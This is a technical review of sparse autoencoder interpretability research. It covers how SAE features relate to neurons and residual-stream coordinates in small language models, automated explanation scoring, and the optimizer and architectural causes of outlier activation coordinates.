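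The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, which matters because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when a researcher sees only their strongest examples. Jermyn scored 412 ranges of activation strength.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median range of a feature scored 12.

The scores measure how easy a unit is to interpret, so they are only indirect evidence of where its weights lie. But the gap between feature and neuron scores is too wide for the SAE to have mostly copied typical neurons, even allowing for a small sample and a single annotator who was also an author.

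Automated scoring was less trustworthy. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each unit and then predict its activations on new text. Claude did much better on features than on neurons. But when they randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result, its features had a higher median score than those from the original transformer. Many of them always fired on one particular token, a pattern that is easy to describe but reflects the text more than the model.

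The shuffled model's features scored lower in the human scoring and also did worse in a test of how features affect the output. In that test, Claude used an explanation of each unit to judge which tokens it would promote, with chance at 50%. Claude's average accuracy was 74% on the real features and 58% on neurons, while the median for the shuffled model was at chance. SAE training doesn't use a feature's effect on the output, so this test is better evidence that the features are properties of the model.

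### Decoder weights in the replication

Nanda used a model with GELU neurons, a smooth variant of ReLU, and trained on web text and Python code. He trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the MLP activations from 2 billion tokens. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 92% of the benefit the model gets from the MLP layer, compared with 79% in Anthropic's main run.

He then measured how each feature's squared decoder weight is distributed over the neurons, something Bricken and colleagues had shown only for individual features. He expected many features to be concentrated on a few neurons. On any given token only a small set of neurons fires, so single neurons and small clusters seemed like useful things for an SAE to learn. Most features turned out to be spread widely:

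| Group | Rule | Share of features | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Top ten neurons hold under 35% | 92.1% | 6,000 |
| One neuron | Top neuron holds over 35%, next nine under 10% | 3.9% | 260 |
| Roughly two to ten neurons | All other features | 4.0% | 260 |

The percentages are small partly because the dictionary is large. If the 260 one-neuron features all belong to different neurons, about one neuron in eight has its own feature. The last group can include features with a dominant neuron. A feature with 60% of its squared weight on one neuron and a total of 12% on the next nine would be in that group, so the share of features with more than 35% on a single neuron is somewhere between 3.9% and 7.9%.

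A feature with equal weights on just 50 neurons also counts as dense, even though it ignores about 98% of the layer.

These figures leave out features that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000, which make up about 60% of the dictionary. Nearly all of these ultra-rare features have almost the same encoder direction, but their decoder directions are indistinguishable from random, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It suggests that they are probably training failures, suppressed by the sparsity penalty before they learned a useful direction. Removing them from the SAE lowers the 92% figure only to 91%.

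Leaving out the features below the frequency cut-off was cautious, because with random decoder directions they would all count as dense, raising the dense share to about 97%. But the cut-off may also have removed some genuine rare features. Bricken and colleagues' features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so Nanda's 92% applies to the fairly common features.

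### Kurtosis and the neuron axes

Nanda also computed the kurtosis of each feature's decoder weights and compared it with that of random Gaussian vectors. Almost all the features, including most of the dense ones, had clearly higher kurtosis than the random vectors. The highest excess kurtosis was around 1,700, out of a possible 2,045. A feature with kurtosis that high has about 91% of its squared weight on one neuron.

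The neuron axes therefore matter even for features that align only partly with a neuron, like the earlier example with a quarter of its squared weight on one neuron.

High kurtosis may also arise because some neurons vary much more than others, and an SAE needs larger weights to reconstruct them. If half the neurons had three times the scale of the other half, otherwise random directions would have a kurtosis of about 5. The basis would still be privileged, because rotating the activations would remove the difference in scale. But the larger weights on some neurons would not reflect what those neurons respond to. Nanda's Gaussian baseline treats all neurons alike, so it can't separate the two explanations. A baseline that gave each neuron its real scale would show how much of the excess kurtosis is not due to scale.

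### Could the spread be noise?

Nanda says he can't rule out that SAEs learn noisy versions of features that are really much sparser. But for a feature that truly lies on one neuron to end up in the dense group, random noise would have to supply about two thirds of its squared weight, and roughly the same is true of a feature that lies on ten neurons.

There is some reason to worry about Nanda's training setup. He used a quarter as much data as Bricken and colleagues, who found that more data made features sharper. He also reset rarely firing features to new random weights, while they reset dead features using examples that the SAE reconstructed badly. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* compares the two reset methods on the same GELU model and finds Nanda's significantly worse at preserving the model's performance, though only for much wider SAEs.

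Nanda's training code also had a bug that let the lengths of the decoder directions drift from 1. He removed the part of each gradient that would lengthen or shorten them, but forgot to reset the lengths after each step, and a step at right angles to a vector still lengthens it slightly. The percentages and the kurtosis don't depend on a vector's length, so the bug doesn't distort them directly. It could still have changed what the SAE learned, because a longer decoder direction lowers a feature's sparsity penalty. Nanda notes that the bug may have affected his other results.

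Randomness left over from initialization could also add noise. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who later found many neuron-matching features in larger models, measured it in a transcoder that keeps only the 64 most active features on each token. For features that don't match neurons, the trained encoder direction had a median cosine of 0.48 with its random starting point, so about 23% of its squared weight still lay along that starting point's direction. In a transcoder with a different activation rule, most of the working features had moved much further. Neither result transfers directly to the decoder of a one-layer SAE, but even 23% is well short of two thirds.

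An SAE can also spread features systematically, by mixing those that tend to occur together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show this with five perpendicular features, two of which are active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features per example, and training moved it away from that solution. Four of the learned features gained a component of the fifth, which was positively correlated with them. When the researchers made the correlation negative, the four gained a negative component instead.

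The mixing happens because it improves reconstruction. In a larger version with 50 features, about 11 active at a time, an SAE limited to 5 active features reached a squared error of 2.73 by mixing them, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. If a model's true features were single neurons, an SAE that was too sparse could therefore spread each one over many correlated neurons, with weights of both signs.

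It's unclear whether this happened in Nanda's SAE, because nobody knows the correct number of active features per token for this model. His SAE was not especially sparse, since *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* offers SAEs for the same model with less than a tenth as many active features per token. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, too many active features also causes mixing, although many of the learned features are still correct.

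One symptom of mixing is that features overlap more than they should. A reader measured the cosines between the more frequent features in Nanda's SAE and found from their variance that these features overlap more than random directions. The cosines were also slightly positive on average, and the extra overlap remained when the reader excluded features concentrated on a few neurons. Nanda replied that the numbers were probably too small to mean much, though he too had expected the features to be close to perpendicular.

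The extra overlap, though small, is evidence against one version of the noise explanation. Adding independent random noise to each feature can't by itself push the overlap above chance, so the features must share some structure. That structure could come from mixing or from neurons with different scales. It could also reflect real similarities between features, since Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar effects on the output, such as their three base64 features, have similar decoder directions.

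A more direct test would be to penalize spread-out weights and see whether the SAE gets worse. Another reader suggested this penalty for the encoder weights, which Nanda had not tried. Shabalin and Piotrowski later ran a related experiment on transcoders and could make the features sparse combinations of neurons with little loss in reconstruction quality. At least in their transcoders, much of the spread was unnecessary for reconstruction, but this doesn't show whether the sparse or the spread-out features are closer to what the model computes.

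### How a spread-out feature can use the nonlinearity

A neuron that fires on French text is easy to understand because it adds up evidence and switches on past a threshold. Nanda had no comparable explanation for what hundreds of neurons do together, which was another reason the dense features puzzled him.

*Some additional SAE thoughts* bases an objection on this. An MLP layer's purpose is to apply a nonlinearity, but a feature spread over many neurons changes each one only slightly, and the nonlinearity is almost linear over such a small change. Dense features would therefore bypass the nonlinearity, and could hardly be where the important computation happens.

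The post's author once believed this argument but later gave it up, and a layer of 100 GELU neurons shows why. When a feature lies on a single neuron, an input of 1 gives an output of 0.84 and an input of −1 gives −0.16, so the neuron responds very differently to positive and negative inputs. If the feature is instead spread evenly, with a weight of 0.1 on every neuron, an input of 1 reaches each neuron as 0.1, and the output along the feature is 0.54. An input of −1 gives −0.46, so the response is nearly linear, as the objection says.

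But an input of 10 reaches each neuron as 1, and the outputs for 10 and −10 are 8.4 and −1.6, ten times a single neuron's outputs for 1 and −1. A feature spread over n neurons therefore needs to be only √n times as strong to get the full nonlinearity, rather than the n times assumed in the objection.

Strong features interfere more with one another. Spreading features over more neurons allows more directions that are nearly perpendicular, but fewer features can be active at once before the interference hides the nonlinearity.

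The signs of the weights also matter. Suppose half of the 100 weights are 0.1 and half are −0.1. For every neuron that receives t, another receives −t, and GELU(t) − GELU(−t) equals t, so the output along the feature is linear at any strength. A dense feature can use the nonlinearity only if its positive and negative input weights are unbalanced.

The Arabic feature, with its large negative weights, is still possible. The example assumes that the neurons' input and output have the same pattern, while a decoder direction describes only the output. The example shows that dense features can perform nonlinear computation, but not whether the ones in Nanda's dictionary do. His evidence that they are meaningful is informal. Six of the first eight features he looked at seemed interpretable, and some of those were fairly dense. He did not test whether denser features are harder to interpret.

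### Weight in the discarded dimensions

In both Anthropic's model and Nanda's, the down-projection discards three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP activations. An SAE trained on the activations has to reconstruct the discarded part too, because its loss weights all errors equally.

Nanda found that a significant fraction of each feature's decoder weight lies in these discarded dimensions. A random direction would have 75% of its squared weight there, give or take about 1.3 percentage points. Across the real features, this fraction varied far more than that.

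Weight in the discarded dimensions isn't itself a sign that a feature is dense, since even a single neuron's axis has, on average, exactly 75% of its squared length there. But the discarded part can change how dense a feature looks. If we remove it from a typical neuron's axis, the remainder adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream as the neuron does. Yet after we rescale the remainder to length 1, its weight on the original neuron is only 0.5, or 25% of the squared weight, with the rest scattered over the other neurons. Nanda's rule would probably class it as dense, although it has the same effect on the model as one neuron.

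Nothing in particular would lead an SAE to learn that version. If a neuron often fires alone, its own axis reconstructs the activations better. So the discarded dimensions probably don't account for most of the 92%, but a feature in the dense group could still affect the residual stream much as a single neuron does.

Nanda suggested training SAEs on the MLP output, where the discarded part is already gone and the vectors have a quarter as many dimensions. He guessed that the features would be much the same. Alignment would have to be measured differently, however, because with 2,048 write directions in a 512-dimensional space, infinitely many combinations of neurons add up to the same vector, and a feature no longer has a definite share of its weight on any one neuron. Its cosine with each neuron's write direction can still be measured. For a random direction, the largest of the 2,048 cosines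 would be about 0.17.

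## Pythia-70M: one interpretability score applied to the MLP and the residual stream

The one-layer studies covered only MLP activations. In the summer of 2023, a small group of researchers compared SAE features with the coordinate axes of both the MLP activations and the residual stream in a deeper model, Pythia-70M. This open language model from the research group EleutherAI has six blocks, with 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer and 512 residual-stream coordinates. The group's first results appeared in a post, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) then extended the comparison to every layer.

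The researchers measured how well a language model could describe what activates each direction, rather than comparing the directions' weights. They compared the average score of SAE features with the averages for neurons, coordinates and random directions.

### The automated explanation score

The score comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Most of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

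The Pythia researchers applied the same method to any direction, in four steps:

1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and computed the direction's activation on every token.
2. They picked the 20 fragments with the highest average activation and showed five of them to GPT-4, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the direction responds to.
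3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5, which predicted the activation on each token of ten other fragments. Five of these came from the top 20 and five were random.
4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over all ten fragments, 640 tokens in total.

A score of 1 means the explanation predicts the activations perfectly, and a score near 0 means it is no help.

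One SAE feature scored 0.38 with a GPT-4 explanation about the dollar sign. In a passage listing the prices £5.99, €6.99 and $9.99, the feature's activation was 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and 0 on the other 11 tokens. The correlation for this passage would be 0.55 if GPT-3.5 predicted activation only on the dollar sign, and 0.98 if it predicted equal activation on all three symbols. A direction with a simple meaning can therefore score badly because GPT-4 described it too narrowly.

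Scoring was expensive, so the post covers only 40 to 150 features per method, and the paper covers 150. Scores vary a lot between features. The first five in one of the paper's dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. If that spread is typical, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09 for the mean of 40 scores and about 0.05 for the mean of 150, so small differences between methods could be sampling noise.

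### SAE features and neurons

For the MLP comparison, the post uses a single SAE on layer 1, the second of the six layers. The SAE has 2,048 features, the same as the number of neurons. Besides neurons and random directions, the researchers tested directions from two older methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance as possible, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible.

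The SAE features scored higher on average than both the neurons and the random directions. PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons, even though the researchers scored PCA's top directions, which gave it an advantage. Roughly the first 30 of PCA's 2,048 directions were highly interpretable, and the rest were no better than neurons.

The SAE encoder adds a bias before its ReLU, and this bias is almost always negative, so weak activations become zero. The neurons and random directions had no such cut-off, which gives SAE features an advantage unrelated to their direction. For example, if a feature is absent but another feature with a cosine of 0.2 to it is active at strength 5, the second feature adds 1 to the activation along the first one's direction. A bias of −1 removes this false signal.

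The researchers therefore removed the bias from the SAE features, which still scored significantly higher than neurons and random directions. They also gave neurons and random directions a negative bias of proportional size, but this didn't noticeably improve their scores. So at least part of the SAE's advantage comes from its directions.

That conclusion holds for the combined score but not for random fragments alone. Explanations of the SAE features without their bias were essentially useless for predicting activations on random fragments. The bias also affects which random fragments the test includes, because a fragment counts only if the activation varies within it. A feature that is usually zero varies only in text related to its meaning, so its random fragments are harder to tell apart from its top-activating ones. This may lower the combined score of directions with a bias.

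In the later paper, Cunningham and colleagues again found many MLP features that were more interpretable than neurons, but they call the result a mixed success because many other features never fired. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons might have fewer than half of its features active enough to score. The procedure skips any direction whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the average leaves out features that rarely or never activate. Neurons are rarely skipped because Pythia uses GELU, which makes their activations almost never exactly zero.

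### Coordinates that stay high through a passage

The post's residual-stream results come from layer 2. On the combined score, SAE features did no better on average than the residual-stream coordinates, which both the post and the paper call the "neuron basis". The coordinates scored clearly higher than random directions, and higher than the neurons did in the MLP comparison.

This result does not follow from the rotation argument. If training treated all directions alike, coordinates should score about the same as random directions. The result suggests that training made some coordinates special. Elhage and colleagues had also found this, and they provisionally attributed it to the Adam optimizer.

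When the researchers scored the top and random fragments separately, SAE features beat every alternative on both. The features lost their lead only when the researchers pooled the two groups.

This can happen because predicting which group a token belongs to also raises a correlation computed over pooled data. Suppose a coordinate averages 8 in its top fragments and 2 in its random ones, with a token-to-token standard deviation of 2 in both. GPT-4's explanation is "text full of numbers", so GPT-3.5 predicts 8 for every token in the top fragments and 2 for every token in the random ones. These predictions explain none of the variation within either group. But over all ten fragments, the correlation is 3/√(3² + 2²), or 0.83, because each group's average is 3 away from the overall average.

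Now suppose an SAE feature is either on or off, and is on for 15 of the 320 tokens in its top fragments and 5 of the 320 in its random ones. GPT-3.5 predicts 15 active tokens in the top fragments and 5 in the random ones, but only 8 and 2 of these are correct. The correlation is 0.51 for the top fragments, 0.39 for the random ones and 0.48 overall. The feature scores much higher than the coordinate within each group, but far lower when the groups are combined.

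According to the post, many coordinates behaved like the one in this example, with activations that stayed high through a whole fragment. The explanations could be used to tell those fragments from random ones, but not to predict which tokens within a fragment had higher values. A few very high-scoring directions were active throughout text made up largely of numbers. Ranking fragments by their average activation makes such cases more prominent because it favours passages with high activation throughout over passages with very high activation on one word.

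So the coordinates in this layer seem to carry some information about what kind of passage the model is reading. The post calls these passage-level features "somewhat neuron-aligned" because coordinates score well above random directions. SAE features were more useful for following how the model processes individual tokens.

Later scoring methods test separately whether an explanation identifies the passages in which a feature is active and whether it identifies the active tokens. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call these tests detection and fuzzing. They compared both with the older method of predicting activations, using 800 explanations of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The older score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection, so for SAE features, which are zero on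 most tokens, it mainly measures whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. A coordinate is nonzero on nearly every token, and its explanation can score high by identifying the passage alone, so the same score can reflect different abilities for features and coordinates.

### Coordinates in the later paper

Cunningham and colleagues kept the combined score as their main measure and applied it to the residual stream in all six layers. Their SAEs for this comparison had 1,024 features, twice the number of coordinates. This time, they also set all negative activations to zero for coordinates and random directions.

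This time SAE features were well ahead on the combined score in the early layers. Their lead shrank with depth. They were about level with ICA in layer 4 and barely ahead of the alternatives in the last layer. They also did consistently better on random fragments alone, especially in the early layers. Dictionaries with fewer features than coordinates scored about as well as larger ones, so the advantage did not depend on having more features than coordinates.

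The lead may shrink partly because of the scoring method. Cunningham and colleagues note that features in later layers are often easier to explain by their effect on the model's output, information that GPT-4 was not given. For example, one last-layer feature makes closing parentheses more likely.

ICA might also have done better with more data. In the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions* (2023), the group's summary of the paper, one of the researchers says that ICA used 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues did check whether ICA and PCA scored lower because SAE features are active less often. They limited the number of ICA or PCA directions active on each token to the average for an SAE, and found that this difference explained at most a small fraction of the gap.

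Cunningham and colleagues report that they did not find coordinates any more interpretable than random directions, which appears to contradict the post. They don't discuss the earlier result there, and the difference could have several causes.

One possible explanation is that the statement comes from a discussion of scores on random fragments, where staying high through certain passages raises a coordinate's score much less than it raises the combined score. If so, the two results may be compatible. Another is the new treatment of negative values. A coordinate can be strongly negative on some kinds of text, and setting those values to zero hides the response. The post's result also came from a single layer and at most 150 directions per method. The evidence that coordinates score higher than random directions is therefore weaker than the evidence that SAE features score higher than neurons,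 a result the group found again in the later paper.

The paper also compares one SAE feature, which fires mostly on apostrophes, with coordinate 21. The coordinate responds to apostrophes too, but with large negative values, which the new treatment would hide. Apostrophes produce a large share of the coordinate's most extreme values but account for very little of its variation at middle and low values.

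Coordinate 21 has the tenth-largest weight in the apostrophe feature, so it accounts for at most a tenth of the squared weight. None of the nine coordinates with larger weights had apostrophes among its top activations, so this feature would have been hard to find by inspecting coordinates one by one.

Another feature in the same dictionary does lie close to a coordinate. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the features that responded most strongly to the apostrophe in "I don't know about that". The top one read mainly from an outlier coordinate, whose values are far larger than those of other coordinates.

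### Readable directions and aligned directions

Apart from case studies like these, the Pythia comparison and Jermyn's blind scoring both measure how interpretable directions are, not how close they lie to an axis. An SAE feature with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a neuron could score higher than the neuron if the small difference in direction removed some interference. Two sets of directions could also have the same average score without sharing any direction.

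The MLP result counts against the SAE having mostly rediscovered the neurons. The SAE had 2,048 features for 2,048 neurons, so if it had learned each neuron once, its features without their bias would have scored about the same as the neurons. The post takes its results as further evidence that features are "only weakly anchored to the neuron basis", but the scores alone don't show how weakly, because features that each combine three neurons could produce the same average score as features that each combine three hundred.

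High scores also don't show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAE features held close to their random starting points scored 0.88 on a similar automated test, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAE features. The constrained SAEs could still freely train their encoders, which determine when a feature fires. When the encoder directions were instead fixed at random, and training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7 (chance is 0.5).

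This problem may be less serious for a model as small as Pythia-70M. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on the residual streams of Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies of those models with randomized weights. In many settings, features from the randomized copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The randomized copies scored relatively low for the smaller models, including Pythia-70M, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

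The scoring models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are also old. They were current in 2023, and OpenAI found that more capable models wrote higher-scoring explanations. Better explanations could help neurons more than SAE features, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things needs a longer and more complicated explanation. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, using Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the explanations, neurons still scored far below SAE features. Counting only the most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' scores but did not close the gap.

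## Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

In large transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Tim Dettmers drew attention to these outlier coordinates in the early 2020s. The architecture gives them no special role. If training treated all directions alike, a large feature would point in a random direction and add a little to every coordinate. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of strength 100 would add only about 100/√1280, or 2.8, to a typical one.

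Something in training must therefore single out individual coordinates, and it might pull SAE features toward them too.

### Anthropic's search for the cause

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. They called a value an outlier if its size exceeded 6, and counted the coordinates that held at least one outlier during a test on 131,072 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates.

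The kurtosis of the token vectors was far above 3 and fell to 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values are tied to the coordinate axes. But high kurtosis doesn't require many coordinates with extreme values. Among 1,280 otherwise Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1, a single value of 20 raises the kurtosis to about 74.

Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the axis-dependent steps in LayerNorm, which were an obvious possible cause of the outlier coordinates. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

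Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model, as described earlier, mixes large and small values and barely changed its loss. The separation therefore doesn't help when the finished model runs, though rounding could still affect the gradients during training.

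To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so all the layers' weights shared one set of axes while the stream used another. The other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both models performed about as well as the original, so transformers don't need outlier coordinates to train well.

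In both models, the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the outliers reappeared when the researchers looked at the vectors along the axes that the layers used, so the outliers follow the axes in which the weights are stored. If they came from rounding in the stream's running sum, they should have followed the stream's own axes.

When each layer was rotated independently, the vectors were only slightly heavy-tailed along each layer's axes. Apparently, a single layer has little effect by itself, and large outliers develop only when many layers share the same axes.

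That left the Adam optimizer as the strongest remaining influence that depends on the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the outlier coordinates to Adam, because they had not trained a model without it.

### Training without Adam

Adam scales each weight's step separately, so its path depends on the axes and can favour one coordinate. Suppose one weight's gradient is 0.01 at every step, while a second weight's gradient averages 0.01 but swings by about 1 in either direction. Plain gradient descent moves both weights equally far on average. Adam's average step, in units of the learning rate, is 0.01/0.01 = 1 for the first weight and 0.01/1 = 0.01 for the second, so the first moves 100 times as fast.

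If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients of both new weights swing, and Adam divides both by about 0.7. In the original axes, each weight then moves by about 0.014 per step, so the first weight loses its advantage. Nobody has shown that outlier coordinates arise exactly this way, but the example shows why Adam can treat a single coordinate differently from a mixture of coordinates.

Two researchers later tested the effect of the optimizer by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with different optimizers. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which moves the weights along an average of recent gradients. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the researchers used a small model. *S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing models,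 cites this contrast as one of several lines of evidence that outliers are a by-product of optimization.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a similar test on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that applies a random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotates the result back.

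| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam's scaling without momentum) | 70 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam keeps Adam's speed but removes the outliers, which is strong evidence that Adam's use of the coordinate axes helps cause them. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam also reduced kurtosis on tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0 with no loss in performance.

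All the models in the table, however, had two other changes. Their normalization used a single learned scale, and their attention layers used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. Softmax divides a token's attention among earlier tokens. The ordinary version makes the shares add up to 1, so when none of those tokens is relevant, the head still has to attend to something, usually the first token.

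When Kaul and colleagues restored a separate scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381 even with OrthoAdam. That makes sense because those scales are tied to the coordinate axes. In one GPT-2-style model with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam cut kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens but only from 515 to 446 on the first token. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference. The effect of softmax is harder to explain, because softmax works on attention scores, which don't change when the stream is rotated, so it shouldn't favour any coordinate. Adam is a major cause of outlier coordinates, but replacing it isn't always enough to remove them.

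### The role of residual connections

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, point to a different cause, the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. In their transformers with residual connections, excess kurtosis rose throughout training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. KL Shampoo, an optimizer that rescales each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry, slowed the rise, but excess kurtosis still ended high. Without residual connections, excess kurtosis stayed close to 0 in a model trained with KL Shampoo from specially chosen starting weights.

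One proposed explanation is that mixing many numbers makes the result more Gaussian. If a layer replaces its input, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of many old ones. If the old coordinates are independent and each has an excess kurtosis of 100, an equally weighted sum of 1,000 of them has an excess kurtosis of only 0.1. A residual connection instead adds the layer's output to the old coordinate. If that output is independent of the old coordinate, Gaussian, and equal to it in variance, the excess kurtosis falls only to 25. If the output has a tenth of the variance, it falls only to 83.

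This account is compatible with the one that attributes the outliers to Adam. Rotating two vectors rotates their sum in the same way, so residual addition treats all directions alike and can't single out one coordinate. But once Adam or a per-coordinate scale has made a coordinate different from the others, residual connections preserve the difference from layer to layer. The SGD and OrthoAdam models had residual connections and still had a kurtosis near 3, so the connections alone don't produce outliers. Ji and colleagues' analysis predicts that removing them wouldn't be enough to prevent outliers if the optimizer rescales weights entry by entry, as Adam does.

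*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) provides further evidence that the architecture affects the outliers. In a model with 130 million parameters, scaling down what each layer added to the residual stream reduced them.

The high kurtosis under KL Shampoo is still puzzling because that optimizer depends much less on the coordinate axes. Per-coordinate scales in the normalization might be responsible, as they were in Kaul and colleagues' experiment. Ji and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that all coordinates have the same distribution, which isn't true of outlier coordinates, so it is better at explaining why heavy tails persist than why a few coordinates have them.

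### Do SAE features follow the outlier coordinates?

SAE features may align with outlier coordinates, but this is unproven. The first suggestion came from an informal 2023 experiment on the residual stream of a small Pythia model. One feature, which fired at the beginning and end of a text's first sentence, was especially consistent across layers and model sizes. The experimenter thought it appeared to line up with the outlier coordinates but had not yet shown this. The write-up of the 12-million-parameter test also mentions "some early evidence" for this alignment but gives no measurements.

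The first-sentence feature is at least plausible, because extreme values tend to occur at particular positions in a text. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) left out the first token and any final punctuation mark when averaging each sentence's token vectors. In most of their models, the vectors for these tokens were orders of magnitude longer than the others.

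*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the closest later measurement. It compares the decoder directions of SAEs trained on the residual streams of ten models with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. In the middle layers, this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance because of massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. The direction should therefore lie mostly along outlier coordinates, but a feature's similarity to it isn't the same as the feature's similarity to a single coordinate.

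Very few features lay close to this direction. Five of the ten dictionaries had no feature with a cosine of at least 0.77 to it, four had one, and one had two. Another 38 to 106 features per dictionary, about 1% of those that ever fired, were partly aligned, with cosines starting at 0.10 or 0.17 depending on the model. These values are modest but well above the typical cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, which is about 0.02.

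The partly aligned features often work together. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and an SAE has to reconstruct (12, 0). One feature along (1, 0) can do this with an activation of 12. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it, with activations of 10 each, because their second entries cancel. Delisle and Tan's SAEs allowed 64 active features per token and did not penalize large activations, so both solutions were equally good. SAEs trained from different random seeds learned different combinations.

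The 1% figure depends on this training rule. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activation to their GPT-2 SAEs, which had 3,072 features, the number of features whose cosine with the outlier direction was between 0.10 and 0.55 rose from 65 to 1,307. Many features can therefore align weakly with that direction even when few align closely.

Other measurements also indicate that a small group of features reconstructs the dominant directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that features active on a large share of tokens tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, and that each pair reconstructs a specific direction in the stream. Delisle and Tan report that some of these pairs in SAEs for Google's Gemma models align with the first principal component. By contrast, typical features are nearly perpendicular to the average activation vector, which large and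 constant coordinates would dominate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured a median angle between 88 and 94 degrees across several families of SAEs, about the same as the angle between two random directions.

### How outliers distort SAE training

A feature can respond strongly to an outlier coordinate even when its encoder direction is nearly orthogonal to that coordinate's axis. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a coordinate that is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If an encoder direction has a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate, the coordinate always adds about 10 to the feature's pre-activation. This is enough to make the feature fire on every token, although the coordinate accounts for only 0.01% of the direction's squared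 weight. With a weight of −0.01, the feature never fires and so never learns.

The share of features that start out dead in this way depends on γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For an SAE with ReLU features, tested on 100,000 tokens, Simon and colleagues derive a share of Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. This share is about 0.001% at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3. Even more features start out dead in an SAE that keeps only its most active features on each token, because the same few features are the most active every time.

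The remedy is to subtract the average vector before training or, equivalently, to initialize the SAE's offset b to that average. The problem is mild in ordinary language models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without dead features for every language model they tested, and subtracting the average made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia.

In language models, differences between tokens cause more trouble. An SAE encoder scores a feature by the dot product of its encoder direction w with the activation vector x, which equals

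‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(w, x).

The score therefore rises with the length of x, also called the token's norm. If w has length 1, a token with norm 10 and a cosine of 0.6 scores 6, while a token with norm 100 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 10. But in most current models, normalization removes most of the information about length before a layer uses the vector. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of random pairs of tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms.

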